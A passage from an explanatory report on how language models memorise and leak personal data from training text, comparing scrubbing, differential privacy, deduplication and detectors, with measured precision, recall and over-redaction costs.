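For emails, the average overlap was 0.90 among the hits and 0.50 among the failures. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. When Luo and colleagues kept only the emails with an overlap below 0.5, the hit rate was close to zero. Generic requests such as "Please list some personal email addresses" also produced very few real addresses.

The result shows that a high hit rate can overstate how much a model has memorised. Some of the high-overlap hits may still have been memorised, because people's addresses usually appear next to their names, so a memorised address would often have a high overlap too. A comparison with unseen addresses, like Cooper and colleagues' test, would distinguish memorisation from guessing.

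*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes prompting GPT-J-6B, another open model, with a blank email header 5,000 times. The replies contained 374 different addresses from the Enron emails in its training data, an archive of messages from the collapsed energy company. The prompt contained no clues to these addresses, so this is real leakage, although a few may be chance combinations of a common name and the company's domain.

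### How far the results apply to newer models

Subramani and colleagues chose Pythia because its training text is public and it comes in many sizes. OLMo, a newer open family, also publishes its data, but the developers of its corpus, Dolma, had already masked the kinds of identifier the study tested for. Most other developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't check whether a plausible address in a model's output appeared in that data.

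Current commercial models are larger than Pythia, which increases memorisation, but their corpora are also larger, which makes any one string rarer. Developers have also trained them to act as assistants, which changes how they respond to prompts but doesn't erase what they memorised. Nasr and colleagues partly reversed such training and recovered training data from production models, according to *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026).

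The best recent measurements cover general text. Barmina and colleagues searched the full training data of three open models, including OLMo 3 32B, whose corpus holds about 6 trillion tokens. They counted outputs that copied at least 50 consecutive tokens from that data. The ranges below cover four model-corpus pairs.

| Prompt | Outputs with a long copied passage |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
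| A sentence similar to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| Nothing | 1.9–41.4% |

The 41.4% figure is for OLMo 3, and most of the longest passages it copied were coding exercises and code. Prompting with ordinary sentences rarely led to copying, so a test that prompts with training text overstates what a typical user would see. But a lone email address is too short to count in this test, and all three models were base models without assistant training. The study therefore did not measure how often a current chatbot reproduces personal data.

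Google's own tests suggest that newer versions of its Gemma models memorise less. Its researchers gave each version 50 tokens from training documents and checked whether it reproduced the next 50. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports detectable memorisation in every ordinary version and attributes the decline to changes in the models' design and training. The figures cover general text as well as personal data.

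### Repetition, corpus size and timing

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted invented biographies into pretraining text to find out what makes a model memorise a detail. Each biography gave details such as a name, birthday, university and email address. The researchers randomly chose how many copies of each biography to insert, from 0 to 256, so that they could separate the effect of repetition from the effect of the text itself.

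When a biography appeared 16 times in a corpus of 100 billion tokens, an attacker who knew all but one detail could almost always get the missing one from a model with 8 billion parameters. Attackers who knew only the name did much worse. Models with 8 billion parameters also memorised biographies from fewer copies than models with 1 billion did.

Memorisation rose more slowly with repetition in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. Wei and colleagues conclude that the risk of memorisation depends on a string's frequency relative to the size of the corpus. If that held at any scale, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens would carry the same risk as 2,400 copies in 15 trillion, the size of Llama 3's training corpus. The 2,400 figure is only a rough guide, because they tested only a fivefold difference in size.

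Memorisation also depended on timing. The final model had forgotten biographies that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but it memorised more when they appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout. Wei and colleagues suggest putting sensitive text early. Developers can do this only with documents they know are sensitive, which excludes those a filter has missed.

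### Scrubbing compared with differential privacy

Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, compared two ways to protect the data used for fine-tuning, scrubbing and differential privacy. Scrubbing filters the data by masking personal information. Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the model by capping each example's influence and adding random noise at each training step.

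Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance for failure. Lukas and colleagues used ε = 8, which permits a factor of about 3,000. That is a weak theoretical guarantee, but the measured protection was much better.

They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and attacked it in several ways.

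| Measure | No defence | Differential privacy | Scrubbing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of identifiers that an attacker extracted | 23% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Share of the attacker's finds that were real | 30% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Masked identifiers reconstructed from their sentence | 18% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct identifier picked from 100 candidates | 70% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Telling whether a sentence was in the training data (0.5 is chance) | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
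| Perplexity on new text (lower is better) | 9 | 14 | 16 | 16 |

Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, so a perplexity of 9 is like choosing among nine equally likely options. Both defences made the model worse at predicting text, scrubbing slightly more so than differential privacy. Part of this loss is unavoidable, since the undefended model's perplexity also rose to 14 when the researchers masked the identifiers it generated.

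Scrubbing looks perfect in the table because Lukas and colleagues used the same detectors to scrub the text and to count leaks. A detector that doesn't recognise "Okonjo" as a name will leave it in the training data and then miss it in the model's output. They acknowledge this, and cite Pilán and colleagues' finding that detectors reach 84–93% recall with training on labelled judgments and 77% without.

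As a rough correction, if the detector misses 7% to 23% of identifiers and the model leaks 23% of those left in its training text, 1.6% to 5.3% of all identifiers would leak after scrubbing. This assumes that missed identifiers leak at the same rate as others. On that estimate, scrubbing and differential privacy leave a similar amount exposed.

Scrubbing misses identifiers that the detector doesn't recognise. Differential privacy protects a record however unusual its contents, but this protection weakens when the same information appears in many records. In an example from Lukas and colleagues, a person's address circulates among a group of email users. Differential privacy can hide whether any one user contributed a message, but the model still learns the address from all of them. The researchers recommend combining the defences, with lighter scrubbing focused on what differential privacy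 leaves exposed, such as identifiers that recur many times.

#### Differential privacy from the start

Differential privacy during fine-tuning can't protect anything the model memorised earlier. *VaultGemma* describes a Google model with 1 billion parameters that was pretrained on 13 trillion tokens, using differential privacy throughout, with ε of at most 2. This means that including any single sequence of 1,024 tokens can change the probability of a given training outcome by a factor of at most about 7. Google's researchers tested about a million training passages and detected no memorisation.

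The guarantee treats each copy of a repeated sequence separately, and some documents appeared up to seven times in the training mixture. For a document with seven copies, the permitted factor is e^(7 × 2), or about 1.2 million, so the formal guarantee offers almost no protection for heavily repeated text. The test result suggests real leakage is far below that limit, but the test looked for 50-token passages, so it doesn't directly measure leakage of short identifiers.

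VaultGemma performed much worse than Gemma 3, an ordinary model of the same size. It scored 39.1 against Gemma 3's 61.0 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, and 11.2 against 39.8 on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. Google's researchers judged the private model to be about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. This loss of ability helps explain why a developer might prefer a filter for most pretraining text, even though it misses some personal data.

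### Ripple effects

A filter that removes one person's data can change what a model reveals about someone else. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia text with Enron email addresses inserted, each exactly once. They then gave the model 25,000 short, unrelated prompts and searched its output for the addresses.

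Some addresses didn't leak soon after the model saw them but leaked later in training. Borkar and colleagues call this assisted memorisation, and it accounted for up to a third of memorised addresses. Later text had reinforced these addresses by repeating fragments of them, such as the same first name in a different address. When the researchers removed later text containing those names and repeated the training, only 10 of 177 such addresses leaked.

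This result complicates the advice to put sensitive text early in training. An address seen early may seem forgotten, but the model can reproduce it after later training on similar addresses. A developer who finds no leaks in a base model should therefore test again after each round of fine-tuning.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the number of addresses in the fine-tuning data. When sampling from its most likely tokens, a model trained on half the addresses leaked 57, and one trained on all of them leaked 283. Adding addresses also increased leakage of those already in the data, in some cases more than sevenfold.

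In the third experiment, the researchers deleted every address that had leaked, fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining data, and repeated the same prompts with greedy decoding. Different addresses then leaked, and it took four rounds of deletion and retraining before the prompts produced no more. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Retraining five times without deleting anything exposed fewer, so chance variation between training runs doesn't explain the effect. The newly exposed addresses were already unusually predictable to the original model, which suggests that they were close to leaking from the start.

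The second experiment suggests that a filter that catches only part of the data can reduce leaks by more than its recall implies, since halving the number of addresses cut leaks by 80%. Subramani and colleagues cite the study as evidence that better filtering can also protect identifiers that the filter missed. The third experiment shows that this protection isn't guaranteed for each person, because filtering may expose someone whose address was previously safe.

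The experiments used different ways of choosing tokens, so their results can't be combined into a single estimate. Partial filtering probably reduces total leakage, but the developer should test the new model for all known identifiers, including those the old model never revealed. A company that deletes one customer's data on request and retrains should do the same. Borkar and colleagues studied only email addresses in small fine-tuning sets, so the effects may not be as large in pretraining.

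### Which missed identifiers matter most

When a filter misses an identifier, much of the harm depends on how often that identifier is repeated in the training data. Lukas and colleagues found that an identifier that appears twice as often in fine-tuning data leaks about twice as often. They contrast this with work by Kandpal and colleagues, who studied general passages in models trained from scratch and found that leakage rose faster than repetition.

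Suppose an archive contains one address that appears 5,000 times and 5,000 other addresses that appear once each, and a filter misses 1% of mentions at random. On average, it leaves 50 copies of the repeated address and single copies of 50 others. If leakage is proportional to the number of copies, the repeated address leaks as often as the 50 others combined. If leakage is proportional to the square of that number, the repeated address leaks 50 times as often as the others combined.

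Misses tend to cluster. If a detector doesn't recognise an address written as "p.raman at example dot org" in an email signature, it will probably miss it in every message. Leaving 5,000 copies in an archive with a million identifiers would lower recall by only half a percentage point. An operator can look for such cases by having someone review the strings that recur most often in the filtered text. Many will be company contact points, which expose nobody, but a private person's details among them are the most urgent to remove.

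Personal data mentioned only once is less likely to leak, but it still can. Borkar and colleagues inserted every address once and still extracted some. Lukas and colleagues found that identifiers seen once could leak from undefended models but never from those with differential privacy. Single mentions matter most in small datasets, because one mention in a fine-tuning set of 10 million tokens makes up the same share of the data as 10,000 mentions in a corpus of 100 billion.

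Frequency alone doesn't explain memorisation either. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that personal data in one dataset's document headers was among its most frequent text, but leaked only when the learning rate was ten times as high. The paper also found that models fine-tuned for a task can memorise personal data that appears only in the input and not in the answers they learn to give. A filter should therefore cover the whole of each training example, including parts that seem irrelevant to the task.

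#### Deduplication

Deduplication removes repeated text from a corpus before training. It complements a filter because it leaves fewer copies of identifiers, including those the filter missed, without needing to recognise them. It also strengthens differential privacy, whose guarantee weakens with each copy. Wei and colleagues recommend deduplication alongside larger corpora. Lukas and colleagues point to a proposal by Zhao and colleagues to combine it with redaction and differential privacy.

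Removing duplicate documents doesn't remove every repeated identifier. If Priya Raman's address appears in the signature of 5,000 different emails, all 5,000 copies of the address stay in the data because no two emails match. Rewording the text around an identifier doesn't help much either. When Wei and colleagues trained a model on paraphrased biographies instead of exact copies, attackers could still recover the personal details. When the biographies were repeated many times, attackers who knew only the name did even better than with exact copies, probably because the model had learned the facts rather than one fixed sentence.

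Repeated text is also still common in large corpora. In Barmina and colleagues' study, the opening of a long copied passage typically occurred between 18 and 71 times in OLMo 3's training data, depending on the prompt. But deleting duplicates would not have eliminated copying. When the researchers prompted another model, Comma, with training text, 5.1% of its outputs contained a copied passage that occurs only once in the training data.

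### Models trained on clinical notes

The tests on clinical notes are more reassuring but narrower. According to Borkar and colleagues, Lehman and colleagues (2021) tried simple techniques for extracting sensitive data from BERT models trained on clinical notes, and largely failed. BERT doesn't normally write continuous text. Lukas and colleagues note that earlier attacks on clinical models also targeted this kind, and they consider models that write text a potentially greater threat.

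The study's closest test to patients' notes used Yelp reviews of dentists, psychologists and other health services. An attacker extracted 13.6% of the identifiers from GPT-2 Large fine-tuned on the reviews, and 6.5% when the training used differential privacy. Differential privacy reduced extraction much less here than on the court judgments. Reviews differ from patients' notes in style and in whose names they contain, so the rates don't transfer directly.

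A hospital that trains a language model on filtered notes can test for leaked personal data better than most developers can. It already has a list of its patients' names, phone numbers and record numbers, so it can search the model's output for them without using the detector that filtered the notes. The search would therefore find leaks that the detector would miss.

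## How are web-scale training corpora filtered, and with what error rates?

A developer that trains a model on web pages has no list of the people they mention, whereas a hospital can search its model's output for its own patients' names. The developer therefore has to run a detector over trillions of words. Developers who remove personal data at this scale mostly use patterns that match a few rigid formats. *Dolma*'s developers judged the detection tool Presidio impractical for three trillion tokens and gave up some accuracy for speed. Subramani and colleagues also call such tools too slow for pretraining corpora, and report that corpus developers have largely ignored personal data.

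Dolma's patterns cover email addresses, IP addresses and US phone numbers. In the housing note, they would catch only Priya Raman's email address, a recall of 1 in 10. They would miss Tobi's phone number because it is British, and no pattern covers names, street addresses, dates of birth or tenancy numbers.

### Are models still too slow?

Dolma's filtering software needed 122 processor-hours per terabyte when its developers used it to reproduce an older web corpus. At that rate, one machine with 192 processors could filter Dolma's 200 terabytes of raw source text in about five days.

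Few developers have published how much computing time a trained detector needs on a whole corpus. *StarCoder* (2023), the report on a code-writing model of the same name, says that running a small token classifier over 815 gigabytes of code and related text took 800 GPU-hours, or about 980 per terabyte. This is far more expensive than pattern matching, partly because a GPU-hour costs many times as much as a processor-hour. But detection added only about 0.25 per cent to the 320,256 GPU-hours used to train the base model.

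*Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* reports speeds for newer detectors, measured on one GPU with chatbot conversations of mixed length in batches of eight. The table estimates the cost of one pass over Dolma's 3.06 trillion tokens, assuming 1,000 tokens per conversation and $2 per GPU-hour. If the conversations averaged 500 tokens, every estimate would double.

| Detector | Inputs per second | GPU-hours for Dolma | Cost |
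|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's | 59.7 | 14,000 | $28,000 |
| GLiNER2-PII | 30.8 | 28,000 | $55,000 |
| NVIDIA's GLiNER | 13.4 | 63,000 | $127,000 |
| Privacy Filter | 6.1 | 140,000 | $281,000 |

At StarCoder's rate, the same corpus would take about 11,000 GPU-hours, close to the estimate for Cisco's detector. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the size of Llama 3's, would cost about five times as much, or $1.4 million with Privacy Filter. These sums are more than many university groups can afford but small compared with the cost of training a leading model. Dolma's other filters cut 200 terabytes to 11.5, so running the detector last would cost about a seventeenth as much as running it first.

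False alarms are a harder problem than speed. Cisco's researchers set a 0.1% false-alarm limit for each of their detector's 12 categories, which don't include names or street addresses. If the detector performed the same on web pages as on chatbot conversations, it could still wrongly flag up to 4.4 million of Dolma's 4.4 billion documents in each category.

### Real identifiers and false alarms in the Pile

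To find the identifiers for their Pythia test, Subramani and colleagues hand-checked 250 detections of each type that their patterns had made, drawn from five kinds of source such as academic text and dialogue. They used the same checks to estimate how many of the patterns' detections across the Pile's 383 billion tokens were real.

| Type | Detections | Expected to be real | Implied precision | False alarms |
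|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16,389,977 | 12,623,478 | 77% | 3.8 million |
| IP addresses | 7,801,628 | 4,411,309 | 57% | 3.4 million |
| Phone numbers | 1,275,862 | 278,332 | 22% | 1.0 million |
| Phone numbers with +1 | 172,326 | 28,987 | 17% | 0.1 million |

The email pattern raised nearly four times as many false alarms as the main phone pattern, but its precision was more than three times as high because of the base rate. It found about 45 times as many real items, so false alarms made up a smaller share of its matches. If the phone pattern had found 12.6 million real numbers along with its million false alarms, its precision would have been 93%.

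There are so many false alarms because ten-digit strings are common and the phone number format excludes few of them. Under the North American numbering plan, neither the area code nor the next three digits can start with 0 or 1, and about 64% of random ten-digit strings meet both conditions. Subramani and colleagues give the example of "MAXINT=2147483647", a line of code that sets the largest value of a common integer type. The number looks like a Dallas phone number with area code 214. If the Pile contained 100 million harmless ten-digit strings, wrongly flagging 1% of them would produce the million false alarms.

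The patterns already included rules to prevent such errors. They reject area codes that don't exist, placeholders such as 123-456-7890, and numbers near mentions of part numbers or ISBNs. An older set of patterns without these rules had a precision close to zero on phone numbers.

Developers could use a small model to check the four patterns' 25.6 million detections. If the model read 200 tokens around each one, it would process 5.1 billion tokens, about 1.3% of the Pile. At the speed assumed above, Cisco's detector would finish in about a day on one GPU. This check would remove many of the false phone numbers, but it couldn't recover anything the patterns missed.

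The estimates are also less exact than they appear in the table. With 250 checked detections, the share of real phone numbers is uncertain by about five percentage points, or roughly 70,000 numbers. In the hand-checked sample, 81 of 250 numbers with +1 (32%) were real, but the estimate for the whole corpus is only 17%, presumably because false alarms were concentrated in the kinds of source that produced most of the detections.

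### Why audits rarely measure recall

The 12.6 million email addresses are the real ones among the pattern's detections. The Pile also contains an unknown number of addresses that the pattern missed. A reader can estimate precision by checking a few hundred marked strings, but estimating recall requires searching unmarked text, where identifiers are rare.

Based on the patterns' matches, the Pile has about one real email address per 30,000 tokens and one phone number per 1.4 million. Showing a miss rate below 1% takes about 300 identifiers of each type, which would mean reading about 9 million tokens for email addresses and 410 million for phone numbers. At 250 words a minute, the reading for phone numbers alone would take one person about ten years of full-time work.

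Subramani and colleagues say they measured only precision because reading whole documents would take a large pool of annotators, and showing the documents to that many people would itself expose personal data.

One less laborious method, which gives a partial answer, is to search for a single type of identifier with a second, broader method. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov et al., 2025) describes a two-trillion-token collection of openly licensed text in many languages. With default settings, Presidio identified only 55–60% of the texts that contained phone numbers, because formats vary so much. Custom patterns raised the figure to 85%, but they probably also flagged more part numbers and codes, as the Pile results suggest.

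Another method is to enrich the sample, so that readers find more identifiers per page. StarCoder's developers did this for code.

### A trained detector for code

Source code contains personal data rarely found in ordinary text, such as passwords and the secret keys that programs use to log in to other services. StarCoder's developers paid 1,399 crowd workers in 35 countries to mark personal data in about 12,000 code files of around 50 lines each. Existing tools had flagged 7,100 of the files as likely to contain rare types such as keys, and the rest were chosen at random. The workers marked 22,950 items.

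The developers then trained a token classifier with about 125 million parameters on part of this data. To improve results on keys and passwords, they also trained it on 18,000 files that two earlier models had labelled. The table compares the classifier with patterns on 4,000 test files.

| Category | Patterns, precision | Patterns, recall | Classifier, precision | Classifier, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
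| Email addresses | 0.962 | 0.975 | 0.977 | 0.989 |
| IP addresses | 0.713 | 0.877 | 0.901 | 0.939 |
| Keys | 0.036 | 0.492 | 0.624 | 0.808 |
| Names | – | – | 0.865 | 0.974 |
| Passwords | – | – | 0.709 | 0.960 |
| Usernames | – | – | 0.522 | 0.748 |

The patterns did almost as well as the classifier on email addresses, although the developers had adjusted the email pattern after seeing its errors on this same benchmark. They did far worse on keys. The test files contained 118 keys, so these rates imply that the patterns found about 58 and raised roughly 1,500 false alarms, while the classifier found about 95 and raised about 60. Keys are random-looking strings, and code is full of others, such as file fingerprints and encoded images.

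A few months earlier, *SantaCoder* (2023), a report on a smaller code model from the same project, reported almost 80% precision and slightly above 50% recall when the same patterns were used to find keys. In the later test, recall was nearly the same, but precision fell to about 4%. SantaCoder's test had only 400 files and 34 keys. StarCoder's developers traced most of the new false alarms to languages such as Go and C#, which the earlier test hardly covered.

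StarCoder's own figures probably overstate the accuracy of both methods. Pattern tools selected most of the files, so identifiers that no pattern recognises are underrepresented, which raises the patterns' measured recall. Identifiers are also more common in these files than in ordinary code, which raises measured precision. The workers' labels, used as the answer key, also contain errors. When the developers inspected 300 files, they found that the workers had caught 91% of keys and 89% of names. For ID numbers, the workers' recall was 53% and their precision 51%, so the developers dropped the category.

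Before the full run, the developers also dropped usernames and, to reduce false alarms, made the filter ignore keys under nine characters and names without a space. The name rule would leave "Tobi" and "Okonjo" in the housing note.

The filter replaced names, emails, keys and passwords with placeholders, and each IP address with one of five invented ones. In discussions between programmers, it changed participants' usernames to labels such as "username_1", but left unchanged any mentions of people who had not taken part.

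### The rules in open corpora

On web pages, Dolma masks up to five detected spans and drops pages with more. Reddit posts are short, so Dolma's developers deleted any post containing even one detected identifier. They also deleted every code file in which the tool detect-secrets found a match. StarCoder's developers blamed the same tool for the false alarms on keys, with overall precision below 4%. If it performed similarly on Dolma's code, most of the deleted files contained no secret.

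The web rule reportedly affected surprisingly few documents. Masking changed 0.02% of them, and dropping removed 0.001%. On Dolma's 3.7 billion web pages, masking at that rate would change about 750,000 pages and at most 3.7 million spans. Subramani and colleagues got 25.6 million detections from the Pile, which is an eighth of Dolma's size, so the Pile's rate per token is more than 40 times as high.

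The Pile includes code and an email archive, and Dolma's earlier quality filters may have removed some contact pages, but these differences seem too small to explain the gap. The filter may have missed most of the identifiers, or the published shares may be fractions printed as percentages. If they are fractions, masking changed 2% of pages, and the density would be similar to the Pile's.

The multilingual model BLOOM was trained on ROOTS, an older corpus of about 400 billion tokens. The developers of ROOTS used an early version of the patterns that Subramani and colleagues later improved. The improved version still has a precision of about 22% on phone numbers, so the early one probably did no better. It also recognises only North American phone numbers, and 70% of ROOTS is in languages other than English.

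More recent corpora cover more types of identifier but still rely largely on patterns. *The German Commons* (2025), a corpus of 154 billion tokens, uses patterns and Presidio to replace emails, phone numbers, IP addresses, web addresses, and card and bank account numbers with a generic substitute for each type. Langlais and colleagues also used Presidio, for the same types except card numbers, but inserted realistic invented values, reasoning that placeholders could make it harder for a model to handle text with real identifiers. Neither project lists people's names among the identifiers it replaces.

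The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how SK Telecom, a Korean company, filters the training data for its language model. The company masks email addresses and numeric identifiers, such as phone numbers, in the text it collects itself, and reviews its rules for false positives. It leaves public datasets as they are because their publishers have already filtered them.

That policy passes on every error the publishers made. Dolma's developers did the same when they took 70 billion tokens of academic papers unchanged from a dataset called peS2o. Langlais and colleagues list peS2o among the datasets with large numbers of email addresses. Many of these are probably contact details that researchers published themselves, so the harm may be small, but using the data unchanged would also let through a private address that the publisher's filter missed.

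### What remained in CommonPool

Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, looked for personal data in DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web. Users had downloaded the DataComp datasets, which include CommonPool and smaller subsets, more than two million times. The curators' main automated safeguard was software that detects faces and blurs them when a user downloads the images.

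The researchers downloaded a random 0.1% of the dataset, or 12.8 million samples. They used software to extract text from the images, ran Presidio on that text and the captions, searched for keywords, and checked the matches by hand. Presidio flagged millions of names and thousands of supposed identity and account numbers, but many were false alarms, including random sequences of digits, so the researchers counted only what they had confirmed by eye.

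They found credit cards with security codes, driving licences, passports, US social security numbers and birth certificates, some belonging to children. One caption gave the full name and medical condition of a child lying unconscious in a hospital bed.

The researchers' most careful estimate was for résumés. They downloaded 3,634 images that matched keywords such as "curriculum vitae", and 805 of these were legible résumés or cover letters that did not look fake. For 168 of them, the researchers found an online profile or news article that shared at least three details, such as a job title and a university. Scaled up to the whole dataset, this gives 136,000 to 200,000 résumés of people with an online presence. Some résumés listed disabilities, religion, or the birth dates of the applicant's children. The estimate is a lower bound, because keywords miss many résumés and some people have no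 public profile.

#### The faces that the filter missed

To test the face blurring, Hong and colleagues ran a second detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random samples. Rekognition found faces in 1,445 images where the curators' detector had found none. Manual checks confirmed human faces in 854 of these, and the rest were drawings or false alarms. At that rate, the full dataset would contain 100 to 119 million images with unblurred faces.

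Rekognition found faces in about 19,000 of the 100,000 samples, and the curators' detector had missed roughly one in twenty of those images. This recall of about 95% by image left more than 100 million images unprotected. Most of the missed faces were small and hard to recognise, but some were clear. The true number of unprotected images is probably higher, because both detectors can miss the same face and the researchers excluded images in which the curators' detector had found some faces but not all.

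The blurring did not remove other data attached to the images. Cameras and phones often store the time and place of a photograph in the image file, and the download software extracts them. About 102,000 images in the sample had location fields, and 28.6% of the fields that the researchers re-examined gave precise coordinates. At that rate, the full dataset would include about 29 million images with exact locations. About 6% of the images with precise coordinates also had a full name in the file.

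Deleting an image from its website does not fully remove it from CommonPool, which is distributed as a list of links and captions. In the sample, 21.4% of the links no longer worked, but their captions remained. Copies of an image can also survive on other websites. The researchers traced a military document showing a social security number to a social media account in the same name, and found that CommonPool had collected the document from a different site.

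### What the large laboratories disclose

The developers of the best-known commercial models have published much less about their training text. *Dolma* reported in 2024 that the makers of proprietary models such as GPT-4 and Claude disclosed little or nothing about it, including its size.

OpenAI's 2026 model card for Privacy Filter comes closest to describing a laboratory's own tools. It lists preparing training corpora among the filter's uses and states OpenAI's aim that models learn about the world and not about private individuals. OpenAI has also tuned an internal version to separate private details from public ones, such as a home address from an official state residence. This distinction matters because web text is full of public figures and company contact details that a model may need to know.

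The model card does not state whether OpenAI has run either version on the text that trains its GPT models. It also gives no figures for how many documents the filter would change or how many identifiers would remain. These figures can't be estimated from the filter's benchmark scores, because its recall varies so much from one test to another. SK Telecom describes its procedure in more detail but reports no precision or recall.

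Outsiders can't fill these gaps with audits like those of the Pile and CommonPool, because only the developer can sample a private corpus.

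## What is lost when a filter removes too much?

The patterns used to scan the Pile produced about 8 million false positives, but that count alone doesn't show how much useful text a filter would destroy by acting on them. The loss depends on what each span contained, what the filter replaces it with, and how people later use the text.

### Kinds of loss

In the table below, the division sum comes from a tutoring transcript and the hospital visit from *PrivacyMind* (2023), a study of how to fine-tune models without exposing personal data. The other two sentences are invented.

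| What goes missing | Original | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about a public person or place | Marie Curie discovered polonium in Paris. | [NAME] discovered polonium in [LOCATION]. |
| A number that carries meaning | 9351 / 7 = 1335.8571 | 9351 / 7 = 1335 [DRIVING LICENCE] |
| The structure of a sentence | Alan Gates visited Crescent Vale Medical Center | visited Crescent Vale Medical Center |
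| A reference to a group of people | The Polish Saturday school needs volunteers. | The [NATIONALITY] Saturday school needs volunteers. |

Redacting the name "Alan Gates" is correct, but deleting it outright can leave a sentence without a subject. *PrivacyMind* warns that fine-tuning on such fragments can make a model write incoherent sentences. Replacing the name with a tag such as [NAME] keeps the grammar intact.

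When a filter replaces something that isn't personal data, a placeholder tag leaves a visible gap, but a realistic surrogate creates a false statement that looks true. Ji, Shen and colleagues, in *Enhancing the De-identification of Personally Identifiable Information in Educational Data*, give the example of a filter that turns "the Newton method" into "the David method". Surrogates hide missed names better than placeholders do, but each false alarm does more damage.

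Some people put their names in a text on purpose. *StarCoder*'s annotators labelled names in the licence headers of code files separately, because programmers usually put them there to claim credit. Masking those names takes away that credit and does little to protect the programmers' privacy.

A filter can also remove little text but much of the vocabulary. In a clinical corpus described in *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025), 60% of the distinct words appeared in only one patient's reports, and these words made up only 3% of all word occurrences. A filter that removed every such word as an indirect identifier would keep 97% of the text but lose most of the vocabulary. The lost words would probably include the names of rare diseases, so the loss would most affect patients with those diseases.

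### Numbers in maths lessons

The most detailed measurements of over-redaction come from *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, which introduced MathEd-PII, a benchmark of 1,000 sessions from a US tutoring platform. The platform had filtered the transcripts with Presidio and its own rules before sharing them, so the researchers never saw the original text. They had a language model judge each redaction from the surrounding conversation, and three of the researchers checked its output on 100 transcripts and refined the prompt.

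The platform's filter redacted something in 4,648 of the 115,620 messages. In 3,015 of those (65%), at least one redaction removed something other than personal data. The filter also missed real identifiers, mostly names, in 201 messages. The researchers' reconstructed examples suggest that small details caused many of these misses. Presidio catches the name in "hey Olivia" but not in "hey olivia", and in "Hi Alex," but not when the comma is missing.

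Most of the false alarms were numbers. The patterns for licence and course numbers specify little more than a run of digits, so they also match ordinary numbers in a maths lesson. The filter labelled the 180 in "180/pi" as a course number and 368000, the answer to an equation, as a phone number. It tagged 941 items as driving licences, but the corrected benchmark contains only two.

The researchers marked the passages with the most mathematical language, which made up 36.6% of the corpus. In those passages, the filter made 2,539 false redactions and 520 correct ones, a precision of 17%. In the rest of the corpus, it made 929 false redactions and 1,455 correct ones, a precision of 61%. The paper reports that 55.5% of all false redactions were in the mathematical passages, but these counts imply 73%. The researchers chose the passage boundaries partly to capture as many false redactions as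 possible, which inflates both figures, although the pattern held at every setting they tried.

The filter removed names in word problems ("If Alex has 5 apples") as well as numbers. In 91% of the messages where it removed a nationality, religion or political group, it removed something that identified nobody. This is one of the few measurements of how filters handle references to groups, and it comes from 235 redactions on one platform.

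#### Better detectors reduced both errors

The researchers then replaced the real identifiers with surrogates, restored the text that the filter had wrongly removed, and tested detectors on the result. Some prompts simply asked the model to find all personal data. Others warned it about numbers in maths tutoring, or told it whether each message came from a mathematical passage.

| Detector | Prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
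|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | – | 0.254 | 0.747 | 0.379 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Plain | 0.831 | 0.620 | 0.710 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Plain | 0.911 | 0.730 | 0.810 |
| GPT-5.2 | Plain | 0.759 | 0.707 | 0.732 |
| GPT-5.2 | Passage labels | 0.800 | 0.720 | 0.758 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Plain | 0.887 | 0.760 | 0.818 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Maths warning | 0.869 | 0.735 | 0.796 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Passage labels | 0.888 | 0.764 | 0.821 |

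The paper's main result is that F1 rose from 0.379 with Presidio to 0.821 with a prompt that took account of the subject. Nearly all of that gain came from changing the detector, since Gemini 3 Pro reached 0.818 with the plain prompt. The warning about maths lowered Gemini's score slightly. Passage labels helped GPT-5.2 more, but raised its F1 by only 0.026.

Presidio wrongly flagged 3,386 dates, about 78% of its 4,358 false alarms, in a corpus with three real ones. Turning off date detection would have raised its F1 to about 0.67 but missed those three dates. An operator can find a category that causes this many false alarms by checking a few dozen flagged items of each type.

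Switching from Presidio to Gemini with passage labels cut false alarms from 4,358 to 190. Misses fell from about 500 to about 470, which is within the margin of error. Recall rose from 0.756 to 0.815 in ordinary conversation but fell from 0.720 to 0.618 in mathematical passages, where Gemini seems to have missed some real identifiers because it was less likely to flag numbers.

The two Claude models show more clearly that both errors can fall together. With the same plain prompt, the larger model had higher precision (0.911 against 0.831) and higher recall (0.730 against 0.620). Moving a single detector's threshold reduces one error but increases the other, while a detector that better distinguishes identifiers from look-alikes can reduce both.

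Fine-tuning can also raise precision while keeping recall high. Ji and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o, working from a prompt, found over 90% of the identifiers in students' writing but had a precision of 0.579. Their GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on a small sample of chats between language teachers and students, reached a precision of 0.971 and a recall of 0.990 on such chats.

A language model helped to write MathEd-PII's answer key, so the key may favour detectors that are also language models. This bias is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because some errors are obvious, such as labelling the number 1335.8571 as a driving licence.

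### Counting what survives

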